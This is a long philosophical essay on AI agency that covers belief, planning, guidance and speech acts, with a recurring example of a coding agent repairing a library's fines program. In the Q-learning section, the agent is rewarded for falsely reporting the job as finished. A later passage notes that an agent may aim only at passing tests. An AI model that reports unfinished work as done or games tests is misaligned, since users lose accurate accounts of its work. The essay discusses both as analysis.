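The distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality is also less clear for trained systems than for thermometers. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) used a similar distinction to conclude that AI systems, including those that learn, do not qualify as agents in Davidson's sense. But nobody assigned a meaning to each internal state of the Othello model. During training, the model developed a state that tracks the board, and this state affects its moves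 whether or not a person interprets it. On theories that base meaning on information or function, this could be enough for the state to be about the board. Keshet would presumably reply that the board still means nothing to the model.

Keshet's strongest point is that a language model doesn't own what it says. A model may state that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, but they can recognise a contradiction as their own and have to answer for it. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether a model that is shown a contradiction in its statements changes its later behaviour, and not just its next reply. Keshet's paper is a philosophical argument and includes no such experiment.

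Even if Keshet is right, the conclusion applies only to responsibility. A cat cannot justify or disown what it does, and nobody holds it morally responsible, but it still acts when it stalks a bird. A language model could likewise lack commitments and still have the simpler beliefs and desires that Davidson's theory requires.

### Whether thought requires consciousness

The standard theory does not require conscious deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on agency, the theory's defenders say that people can act on beliefs and desires without consciously considering them, which helps the theory account for habitual movements such as those of an experienced driver. But the driver is still a conscious being, so the example does not show whether something with no experiences could have beliefs and desires.

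Functionalism and interpretationism both allow a system to have beliefs without experience, since neither defines belief in terms of experience. Keshet comes closer to requiring experience. He says that a thermometer neither experiences nor understands temperature, and he counts the lack of evidence for a first-person perspective against language models, though he takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality consists of. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues treat belief-guided agency as one of the indicators of consciousness that Butlin and colleagues listed in 2023. They stress that meeting this indicator would not prove consciousness, and they describe their results as information processing, not subjective experience. They therefore use "belief" for something a system could have without feeling anything.

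The disagreement matters because few experts think current AI systems are conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a 2020 survey in which 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that they were, and 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. That survey predates ChatGPT, but in a more recent one the median AI researcher put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Anyone who shares these doubts and thinks belief requires experience should be at least as doubtful that language models believe anything, but a functionalist with the same doubts can still conclude that they do.

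## What planning requires and how far language models do it

A cat that wants a bird and believes there is one in the hedge has a reason to pounce, and it can do so without a plan. Planning also takes account of what comes later. Respondents in the 2007 survey judged which characters were better at making plans without having to say what planning involves. Philosophers and computer scientists have described it, but their accounts differ in how much they require. On the least demanding account, a system plans if it has learned to take steps because of what they lead to. A stricter account also requires the system to choose its steps by predicting their results. The philosopher Michael Bratman also requires a planner to commit itself to a course of action and work out the details along the way.

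### Learning what a step is worth

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares two ways of training an AI system. In supervised learning, the system learns the correct output for each input, and its outputs don't affect which input comes next. Image classifiers learn this way. In reinforcement learning, the system gets a numerical reward instead of the correct answer, and its outputs affect which inputs come next. For example, a program learning an Atari game gets only changes in its score as feedback, and a move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach the part of the game where it can score the most.

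Such a program has to learn the instrumental value of its moves, meaning what they contribute to later success. Researchers usually measure this by adding up future rewards, after multiplying each one by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose developers are training the library's coding agent, which has just corrected the faulty comparison. The fines are now right but the reminder letters are broken, so the agent gets 4 points if it reports the job as finished. If it first runs the tests and repairs the letters, it gets nothing for those two steps, then 10 points for reporting a program that works. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the longer route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 points, which is more than the 4 for stopping early. With γ at 0.5, the longer route is worth only 2.5 points, so the agent does better by stopping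 early.

A method called Q-learning can find these values by trial and error. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The table shows the estimates after each trip along the longer route, assuming they all start at zero and the system corrects each error in full.

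| | Run the tests | Repair the letters | Report a working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one trip | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After two trips | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| After three trips | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

After three trips, running the tests looks better than stopping for 4 points because credit for the final reward has passed back to the steps that led to it. The system has never received a reward for running tests, and it has not predicted what they will show.

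Sensitivity to instrumental value is the least that planning could require, since a system without it takes no step for the sake of a later one. Many people would still hesitate to call this planning. Butlin offers it as a mark of agency, and says that planning with a model supplied by a programmer, as the delivery firm's route program does, is not enough for agency because it involves no learning.

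Butlin also holds that whether a system is an agent depends on its history. Engineers could record what the trained agent does in every situation and use supervised learning to produce a copy that behaves identically. In his view the copy is not an agent, because its training did not depend on the results of its actions. This is a serious drawback of the theory, since no test of behaviour could tell the two apart and the library would have no practical reason to prefer one to the other.

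Language models begin with training that resembles supervised learning. Butlin concludes that models with only this training are not agents, because their predictions don't change the next word in the training text. He says that to produce one output for the sake of a later one, a model needs training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and some way to evaluate whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on complete coding tasks, with a reward at the end for a working program, would meet both requirements.

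### Choosing by predicted results

Some reinforcement learning systems also learn a model of their environment, which represents what each action leads to. Butlin's example is the R-Max algorithm, which keeps one table of the expected situation after each action and another of the expected reward in each situation. It adds up the expected rewards for each possible sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

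A coding agent that worked this way would represent that the reminder letters use the same comparison as the fines. It could predict that correcting the comparison would break the letters, and prepare both edits before running any tests. An agent that had only learned the value of running tests would discover the problem with the letters when it ran them.

This kind of choice requires more than prediction. Butlin imagines a chatbot that has learned from human dialogue to predict how a user would respond to each thing it might write. It could choose its words for their instrumental value only if it could also evaluate the predicted conversations and use those evaluations to decide what to write. Since language models are trained to predict, it is harder to establish that their predictions guide their choices than that they make predictions.

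Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, include this kind of choice in their definition of agency, which requires actions to follow rationally from a model of the world. In their framework, a system has beliefs about the state of the world and preferences about what it will observe. It scores whole sequences of actions by how well the expected results match its preferences and how much they would reduce its uncertainty. In their example, an agent in a maze with cheese and an electric shock can go left, right or to a cue. A good plan can therefore begin with a step that only provides information, as when the library's agent searches the folder for "due date" before changing anything.

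### Plans as commitments

A system that predicts results could compare all its possible next actions afresh at every step, but people rarely do this. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions about the future as parts of larger plans that shape a person's later reasoning. He thinks Davidson missed the commitment involved in such an intention by comparing it to an interim report on what currently seems best.

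In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes his intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. His plan is partial because he still has to work out how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine before he has considered its merits. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he then weighs speed and convenience against cost.

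*Rational Planning Agency* (2017) names three norms that govern a person's plans. *Consistency* requires the plans to fit with each other and with the person's beliefs. *Means-end coherence* requires the person to fill in the missing steps in time to carry the plan out. *Stability* requires the person not to reopen settled questions without good reason.

Stability is the most distinctive of the three. Suppose someone decides to go to the theatre rather than a piano concert, then finds on arriving that the tickets cost more than expected. They might prefer the concert if they reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, which may outweigh the gain. So it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would have dropped on reflection. Bratman adds that people usually rely on habit to settle whether to reconsider, and that these habits are reasonable if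 they serve the person well enough in the long run.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. One component proposes ways to complete existing plans, and another proposes options when the surroundings change. A filter removes options that conflict with the agent's plans, unless an override lets an important one through, and the agent deliberates only about the options that remain. If the override is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders constantly and its plans save it no effort, but if it is not sensitive enough, the agent carries on when it should have stopped.

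In the library example, an agent of this kind might decide to correct the fines without changing how the program stores dates, and leave the exact code for later. After the test failed, it would have to work out how to repair the letters, and it would not consider any repair that changed the stored dates. It would normally keep to its plan if it noticed a slightly neater way to write the comparison, but it would reconsider if it found that the stored dates were themselves wrong.

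Bratman argues that people need plans because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Language agents may also need to commit to plans, even though they run on fast computers, because each model call costs money and the context window holds a limited amount of text.

### Preparing later words

In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" depends on the word after it, "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used sentences like this to look for planning that a model does not write down. They set two conditions for such planning. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes it to write earlier words that fit the later one, such as "an" before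 "accountant". After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, but that is not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Where "an" was correct, the largest model predicted it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always predicted "a". They then found internal features that represented the coming word, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed to predict "an", multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely.

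These models evidently look ahead, but "an" is also the best prediction of the next word. Butlin denies that looking ahead amounts to agency if it serves only to predict the next word. The result is therefore evidence that the models have one ingredient of model-based choice, a representation of something still to come that affects the present output. It does not show that they compare possible outcomes and pick the better one.

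To write a rhyming line, a model has to plan further ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers activated features for a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended the new line with that word 70% of the time, and often changed the earlier part of the line to fit.

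Smaller open-weight models have given more mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets and altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The largest model, which normally rhymed about 60% of the time, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the altered lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did, so the model showed forward planning but little backward planning. The larger models did sometimes prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

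Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal states at the line break. The classifiers worked better on larger models in all three families, but when Ma and Rui intervened on those states, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

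*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) is the most sceptical of these papers. Its experiment added a word's features while open models wrote the whole line. The word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them, and the rhyme never changed to match it. The intervention affected only the next word. This is good evidence that those features do not encode a plan, but the method finds only features that produce a rhyming word, so it could miss a plan represented in another way.

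The open models in these studies are smaller than the ones that run today's best agents, and several measures of planning improved with size, so the negative results are weak evidence about those larger models. Training may matter too. Hanna and Ameisen point out that when a model learns to predict text, the training text supplies the right next word even after a bad prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so learning to plan helps it more.

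### Using abilities in pursuit of a goal

A coding agent also writes much of its reasoning down, and its actions can show whether it works towards a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by comparing a model's result with the result it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

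goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If it builds a 16 cm tower, it scores 0.5, because it made half the improvement over chance that its measuring allowed. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows, so a high score is not a sign of skill at planning.

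The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. They added random error to each measurement of a block's height and told the models that repeated measurements would help. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

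Repeating a measurement is useful only for the tower it makes possible, so these models responded only weakly to instrumental value. They did better when they knew the heights and had to choose an arrangement of two towers and build it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1, even though the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. This is some evidence of model-based choice, since they had to compare arrangements before building one. Building the chosen towers despite the disturbances is also some evidence of the persistence that Bratman describes.

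Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not close the gap. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with measuring carefully. Their tests use only blocks and date from March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models' stated preferences treat some things as means to others. It used 20 invented two-step processes, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two outcomes. In one, the first starting state led to the good outcome 70% of the time and the second only 20%. A model that values the good outcome at 10 and the bad one at 0 should value the starting states at 7 and 2. The preferences of more capable models fitted this pattern better. This is fairly direct evidence that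 models value some things as means in their stated preferences, but they may not act on those preferences.

### What success on long tasks shows

Everitt and colleagues recount that several groups tested language models on planning benchmarks in 2024 and concluded that the models lacked critical planning abilities. Those results no longer describe current models, which have largely solved many benchmarks that were hard even in 2025. Task length is usually measured in human working time, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

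The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its high effort setting.

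An agent can complete a day's work without having planned the day, because feedback can do much of what a plan would do. The library's agent repaired the reminder letters because a test failed, and it could have done so without ever predicting that they would break. A long job may consist of hundreds of such corrections.

Success on long tasks is still strong evidence of sensitivity to instrumental value, because most of the steps, such as opening a file, are useful only for what they allow later. It is weaker evidence of model-based choice, which is best tested by tasks where feedback comes late and early mistakes are hard to undo. If the librarian also mentioned at the start that the program will soon have to serve three branches with different rules, an agent that predicts the results of its choices should write the first correction differently. Doing so would be backward planning in Hanna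 and Ameisen's sense, on the scale of a whole project.

An agent's success also doesn't show which goal it was working towards. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objective may still appear competent and helpful, because good behaviour serves that objective too. An agent that aims only to make the tests pass will look like one that aims to charge readers correctly, until it meets a fault that the tests don't cover.

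### Where the plan is kept

An AI agent can follow a plan through a long task even if its language model did not make the plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness. A programmer could write a harness that always asks the model to search, edit, test and report, in that order. The plan would then be the programmer's, and following it would be no evidence that the model can plan.

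The plan may also be in written notes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes agents that store their goals in readable, ordinary language. The library's agent might keep a file that lists three jobs: correct the comparison, repair the letters, and run all the tests. If the model wrote the list, it did at least some planning, but the file preserves the plan between steps.

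Notes matter most for Bratman's account, because a model call retains nothing once it ends, and a commitment can last from one call to the next only if something outside the model records it. Notes can do much of what Bratman asks of a plan, since they are partial, set the next problem and can rule out options. But they are a commitment only if they control what the agent does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) observes that a language model may reason fluently without maintaining durable commitments, and that a memory system may store facts without any way to determine when they matter.

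Changing the notes would show whether they have this control. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses a similar test. In each trial the model must give one of six responses, such as choosing option A or B, deferring, or recalling a prior commitment. The researchers change a reason, a memory, a veto or a commitment and check whether the response changes as it should. They also change irrelevant details, which should not affect the response. A model that passes is responding to the commitment it has been given, which is part of what Bratman requires. But a single response can't show stability, which means keeping to a decision as work continues and new options appear.

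A longer test could offer the library's agent a slightly better method halfway through the repair, and later give it evidence that the stored dates are wrong. An agent with commitments of Bratman's kind would usually ignore the better method but respond to the evidence. The test should also continue after the harness replaces a long record with a shorter one. If the shorter record omits the decision to leave the stored dates alone, the agent may change them even though it has no reason to reconsider.

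Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define planning as forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time in pursuit of goals. A coding agent that writes a list and works through it meets this definition, even if the list is in a file and the model itself looks only a short way ahead. Chai and Railton leave open how far such agents can get towards genuine logical reasoning, or towards reasoning about what would happen if things were different. An agent needs the second ability to foresee that the letters will break.

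## When a system's output counts as an action

When the library's agent corrects the fines program, a few characters in a file change. A failing disk could change the same characters. Calling the correction an action means the agent did it, whereas the disk error merely happened. Davidson explained the difference by the belief and desire that caused the movement in the right way. In 1978 Harry Frankfurt looked instead at what happens during the movement. His answer is useful here because it can be applied to a language agent without first settling whether language models have beliefs.

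### Frankfurt on guidance

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, sets out and defends Frankfurt's account, in which a movement is an action if the agent guides it as it occurs. For Frankfurt, purposive behaviour has a mechanism ready to compensate for interference, and this mechanism must be independent of whatever caused the interference. Not all purposive behaviour is action, because the guidance may come from a mechanism inside the agent rather than from the agent. For example, a person's pupils widen as the light fades, but the person isn't guiding them.

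A mechanism can guide a movement without intervening in it. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but still guides the car by being ready and able to intervene. Davidson's climber, whose nerves loosen his grip on the rope, has lost that control. Di Nucci argues that cases like the climber's trouble people because control is missing, so an account of action should include control, whatever caused the movement.

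*Mind and Reality Lecture 11* explains another of Frankfurt's arguments, which is about spiders. A spider acts when it scuttles across its web, but not when somebody moves it across. Frankfurt held that this is the same contrast as the one between what people do and what merely happens to them. Since spiders neither form intentions nor deliberate, the contrast cannot consist in intention. The lecture suggests that a critic should challenge the claim that the two contrasts are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this objection by distinguishing levels of action, with the spider's goal-directed activity above involuntary behaviour but below intentional action. On that view, a language agent could act as a spider does even if it doesn't act as a person does.

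Frankfurt's account suggests testing a system by interfering with it and observing how it responds. When the library's agent broke the reminder letters, it read the error message and repaired them. In Everitt and colleagues' block world, the best models built the towers they had chosen even though the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones. Both the agent and the models compensated in the way Frankfurt describes. A fixed script that only replaces one line of code could make the same edit as the library's agent, but it would not repair the letters if the edit broke them.

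The test also works on text. Suppose the software forces a wrong word into a model's answer, so that it begins "The capital of France is New York". A process that only continues text would go on to describe New York, whereas a guided one would correct the answer to Paris. Models trained to reason at length often correct an earlier step, so there can be some guidance within a single model call. That guidance can correct the text but not its effects on the library, because the model gets no information about those effects until the next call.

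It is harder to decide whose guidance it is. In the lecture's examples, a web's structure guides the spider and roads guide drivers. The tests guide the coding agent in the same way. Being able to stop a movement doesn't make it one's own. A patient could stop a physiotherapist who is gently lifting the patient's arm, but the physiotherapist is still the one lifting it. Likewise, the agent's edits don't become a librarian's actions just because the librarian watches with a finger on the stop button, even though the librarian looks rather like Frankfurt's driver. It seems better to ask what makes the corrections that keep the behaviour on course. The model and harness produced the second edit, while the librarian could only have halted the work. If the librarian rewrote half the commands before approving them, the guidance would be shared.

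### Promises, orders and tool calls

Speech acts are things people do by producing words, such as promising, giving orders and stating facts. Producing the words is not enough to perform one. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Williams and Bayne point out that someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone asserts nothing, and neither do ants that happen to spell it out in the sand.

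Williams and Bayne ask whether chatbots can assert, meaning state something as true, and there is a fair case that they can. Developers train chatbots to be informative, which arguably gives their statements the function of being true. People treat a false statement as a fault in an answer but not in a short story, so they evidently distinguish between kinds of output. Chatbots also defend their statements, explain them, and withdraw them when a user shows that they are wrong.

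The case against counting a system's output as an assertion is that asserting seems to require understanding, beliefs and intentions, and some grasp of the listener's mind. On Paul Grice's account, the speaker must intend the listener to form a belief partly by recognising that intention. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot learn causal relations, that a theory of mind is a kind of causal theory, and that the models therefore cannot perform speech acts. The first of these claims is hard to reconcile with coding agents, which regularly find the cause of a failed test by changing one thing and running the test again.

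Butlin and Viebahn (2025), as reported by Williams and Bayne, raise a more durable objection. They argue that a speaker can assert something only if listeners can sanction it for getting things wrong. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Some chatbots meet the first two requirements, since human ratings shape them during training. A thermometer that recalibrated itself after enough presses of a complaints button would also meet them, but it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything. It has no interests that a loss of credibility could harm, and Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots have none either.

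Williams and Bayne reply that assertion has an early form, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day has only part of what an adult has when making a statement. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of strengths. This view of assertion is sensible because understanding and sensitivity to correction come in degrees. It works less well for promises. Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, deny that promising comes in degrees, and they seem to be right about promises, because if a promise to the librarian is broken, either there is somebody to hold to it or there isn't.

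To keep a promise, a system must also be able to act later. A chat assistant might write, "I'll check tomorrow that the fines are right," but nothing will run tomorrow unless the librarian sends another message. *Empty Commitments* (2026) looks for commitments like this one, which it defines as any promise, offer or pledge to do something after the assistant's turn ends. It doesn't count "I can help you set reminders", which only describes an ability, or a report that a reminder has been set. It rightly treats whether the assistant can keep a commitment as a separate question, because that depends on the software around the model. An agent with a schedule could keep the promise about the fines by adding an entry for the next day.

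When a machine's words commit someone, they often commit an organisation. Williams and Bayne discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind them all. Similarly, when the library's program prints a notice that a reader owes 40p, the council is charging the reader. An order from the library's agent to a member of staff would have only the authority the council had given it.

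This arrangement doesn't extend to a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has endorsed its outputs in advance. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* finds a gap in responsibility here, since speech creates commitments between particular speakers. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether an email offering someone a job still makes an offer if the recipient can no longer be confident that a person wrote it.

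Words can have effects even when they are not speech acts. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an airport announcement of a gate change, which is an assertion when an employee makes it and might seem to be one too when a computer does. Passengers walk to the new gate whether or not the computer's announcement is an assertion.

Tool calls avoid most of this dispute. A command to write the new comparison to disk changes the file whether or not anyone understands, believes or trusts the command. The objections to chatbot assertion concern what passes between a speaker and a listener, but the harness is not a listener and carries out the command mechanically. A system could therefore be able to act without being able to promise anything, just as a cat can act but cannot make promises.

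### Four systems, clause by clause

Frankfurt assumes there is a creature that can guide its behaviour. Wong separates whether a behaviour is an action from whether the system is an agent. When it is unclear whether the system is an agent, Wong argues that this question should be answered first, because a system's behaviour cannot be an action if the system cannot act.

Franklin and Graesser's definition offers a way to answer this question. The table applies its six clauses to a single model call, a chat assistant, the language agent that repaired the fines program, and a persistent agent. The persistent agent in this example looks after all the library's software. It starts up at night, reads its notes and the day's complaints, makes repairs, writes new notes and decides when to check again.

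| Clause | Single model call | Chat assistant | Language agent | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an environment | Barely: it meets only a prompt | Yes: a conversation | Yes: a folder of files | Yes: the library's computers |
| Senses it | Only as a payroll program does | Yes: the user's replies | Yes: files and test results | Yes: files, tests and complaints |
| Acts on it | Only as a payroll program does | Yes: on the user | Yes: edits and commands | Yes: edits and commands |
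| Over time | No | No: nothing runs between turns | Yes, until the job ends | Yes, if it sets its own schedule |
| Affects what it senses later | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from one day to the next |
| In pursuit of its own agenda | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Result if supplied goals count | Not an agent | Not an agent, narrowly | An agent during the job | An agent |

The entries in the agenda row are all the same because developers or users supplied all the goals. The bottom row follows Franklin and Graesser, who accept goals that a designer built in.

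Several of the other entries are open to argument, starting with the "No" for a single model call under later sensing. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so it seems to act on a text and then sense the result hundreds of times in one call. The entry is "No" because the model is using its own intermediate results, as a payroll program does when it adds each person's wages to a running total and reads the total back when it reaches the next person. Nobody would say that the payroll program is sensing its environment.

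Sensing an environment is useful because the environment can change without the agent's help. Someone doing long division on paper reads back what they have written, as a model does, but they may learn something new because the paper can smudge. While a model call is running, nothing outside it changes the text, so reading the text back provides no new information.

The software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities the network has computed, so the network's output doesn't determine which token comes back. One could therefore treat the network alone as the system and the random choice as part of its environment. Franklin and Graesser can't easily rule this out, since on their view a system is an agent only relative to some environment. But that environment would contain only a text and a random number generator. Even if the network were an agent there, that wouldn't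 affect whether it acts on the library's program.

Whether a user's reply counts as sensing also depends on the environment. Franklin and Graesser write that an agent needs nobody else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. When a chat assistant helps with the fines program, the librarian does all of this by pasting in the code, trying the correction and reporting what broke. Only the librarian senses the library's computer, and the assistant learns about it from the librarian.

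The librarian can also be the environment. Suppose the assistant is teaching a new librarian how the fines work. It asks a question, gets a wrong answer and tries a simpler explanation. The replies show how well the librarian understands the fines, which is what the assistant is trying to change, rather than reporting on something else it is working on. They also depend on what the assistant has just written far more directly than next month's working hours depend on this month's wages. In this environment, the assistant senses, acts and affects what it senses later.

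A chat assistant still fails the "over time" clause because, like the payroll program, it does nothing after it finishes until somebody calls it again. The software keeps a record of the conversation and includes it in the next call, but that doesn't keep the assistant running in between. A payroll program keeps records too, such as the tax each person has paid since April, and Franklin and Graesser still describe it as going into a coma between runs. Someone playing chess by post can think about the game between letters and write again if no answer comes, whereas a chat assistant can't do either. This conclusion doesn't cover the many products sold as chat assistants that now search the web or run code before they reply, since each of those turns is a short job by a language agent.

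The case for the language agent is easier to make. Franklin and Graesser's file-maintenance program, Sumpy, senses through Unix commands such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, and acts through others such as `cd`, which moves to a different folder. Coding agents use the same commands. Franklin and Graesser also write that a software agent typically keeps running until it "decides not to". The library's agent stopped when the model's output contained no further tool call, so its own output ended the run. It was inert afterwards, which makes it an agent for only a few minutes, much as the sea squirt is an agent for only part of its life.

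A persistent agent raises the problem of the coma again, because nothing runs between one night and the next. A timer alone doesn't solve it, since a payroll program that started itself every month would still not satisfy the feedback clause. The library's persistent agent does satisfy it, because it learns from the next day's complaints whether its repair worked.

A system can pause and still be an agent. Franklin and Graesser count Sumpy as one even though one of its parts puts it to sleep when the computer is busy. The important thing is probably how a pause ends. If the agent puts off a check until Thursday because the next reminder letters go out on Wednesday, waiting is part of what it is doing. But if an administrator's timer starts the same job every night and no notes carry over, the library has a series of short-lived agents.

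Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give memory a larger role than Franklin and Graesser do. In their model, an agent's actions depend on its environment, the range of things it can do, and its *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved. Its actions change all three, and it develops new goals as it acts. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack other objects. They conclude that language models with tools are not yet agents, because people prepare them for particular tasks and prescribe what they should learn.

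Suppose two libraries install identical copies of the persistent agent. After a year, one copy has learned that its branch closes on Mondays, and the other has learned to distrust a faulty scanner. The two would now handle the same complaint differently because of what had happened to each. Copies without memory could not diverge in this way. But Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil report that an earlier system with memory sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished a true one, and an agent that acts on a false memory is not guided by its history.

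### Which thing is the agent

The result for the language agent applies to the model, harness and tools together. People also use "agent" for the individual parts.

The trained model on its own is a file of numbers. Until something runs it, it is no more situated in an environment than an algorithm in a textbook. When it runs, the same model may serve thousands of conversations that share no surroundings or task. Within the library's agent, each model call works like a subroutine, a piece of a program that runs when another piece calls it. Franklin and Graesser note that an agent's subroutines need not be agents, for the same reasons that programs need not be.

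The harness senses and acts, but it needs the model to determine which command to run next. How much it depends on the model varies. If a programmer has fixed every step and the model only fills in the wording, the harness alone may meet the clauses, as a thermostat does.

The character is harder to classify. A chatbot usually has a name and a manner, and users tend to think of that character as the one who helps them. Williams and Bayne attribute to Mallory the view that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe, in which the character makes statements only as a character in a story does. They object that this view treats chatbots like calculators, although chatbots come much closer to human abilities with language. But their objection is about the system, so it can be right even if the character is fictional.

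Characters have a better claim to being agents when each has its own memory. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. All its residents run on the same language model, but each starts with a paragraph describing an identity. John Lin is a patient pharmacist, and his son Eddy is an outgoing musician. Each resident meets different people, remembers different things and plans accordingly. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these residents can count as genuine agents within the simulation. Park and colleagues claimed only that the behaviour was believable. If Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are right, one model can run many agents, and John and Eddy are distinct because of their memories and situations.

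If the library replaced the model inside its persistent agent but kept the notes, schedule and tools, the work would continue, perhaps in a different style. If it kept the model and deleted everything else, the work would stop. This is a reason to identify a persistent agent with the lasting arrangement of notes, schedule and tools rather than with whichever model it currently uses.

Teams can be treated the way Franklin and Graesser treat Sumpy. Each loop that searches for faults, writes corrections or checks them is a subagent if it can run commands, see the results and pursue its own task. The team is also an agent if it maintains the library's software all year. If a developer assembles it for one repair and then shuts it down, it is closer to the scheduling agents that disperse after arranging a meeting, which Franklin and Graesser call a society.

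Whether a model counts as an agent can depend on how its team is designed. In a layered team, one model might read the files, another decide what to change, and a third make the edits without seeing the results. Franklin and Graesser's reasoning about layered designs implies that none of the three would be an agent, although the team might be. The number of models in a team is therefore not a reliable count of its agents.

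*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes writing with software that predicts the next phrase from the writer's own documents and style. The writer accepts a phrase that feels like their own, although they didn't write it. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency because the prediction arrives while the writer's intention is still forming. If the librarian had repaired the fines program this way, accepting half a line at a time, it would be hard to say that either the librarian or the software alone had made the edit.

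### Barandiaran and Almendros on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a language model is an autonomous agent. They start from the 2009 definition of an agent as a self-maintaining system that regulates its exchange with its surroundings. This definition sets three conditions. *Individuality* requires a system to produce or sustain itself and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. *Normativity* requires this process to make some things good or bad for the system. *Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A patient in a nurse's care may benefit from everything that happens without being the source of it.

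A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Because its metabolism builds its body, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it steers accordingly. Barandiaran and Almendros find that ChatGPT does not meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meets the condition of asymmetry. They were judging the systems of 2023 and early 2024, and some of their reasons have held up better than others.

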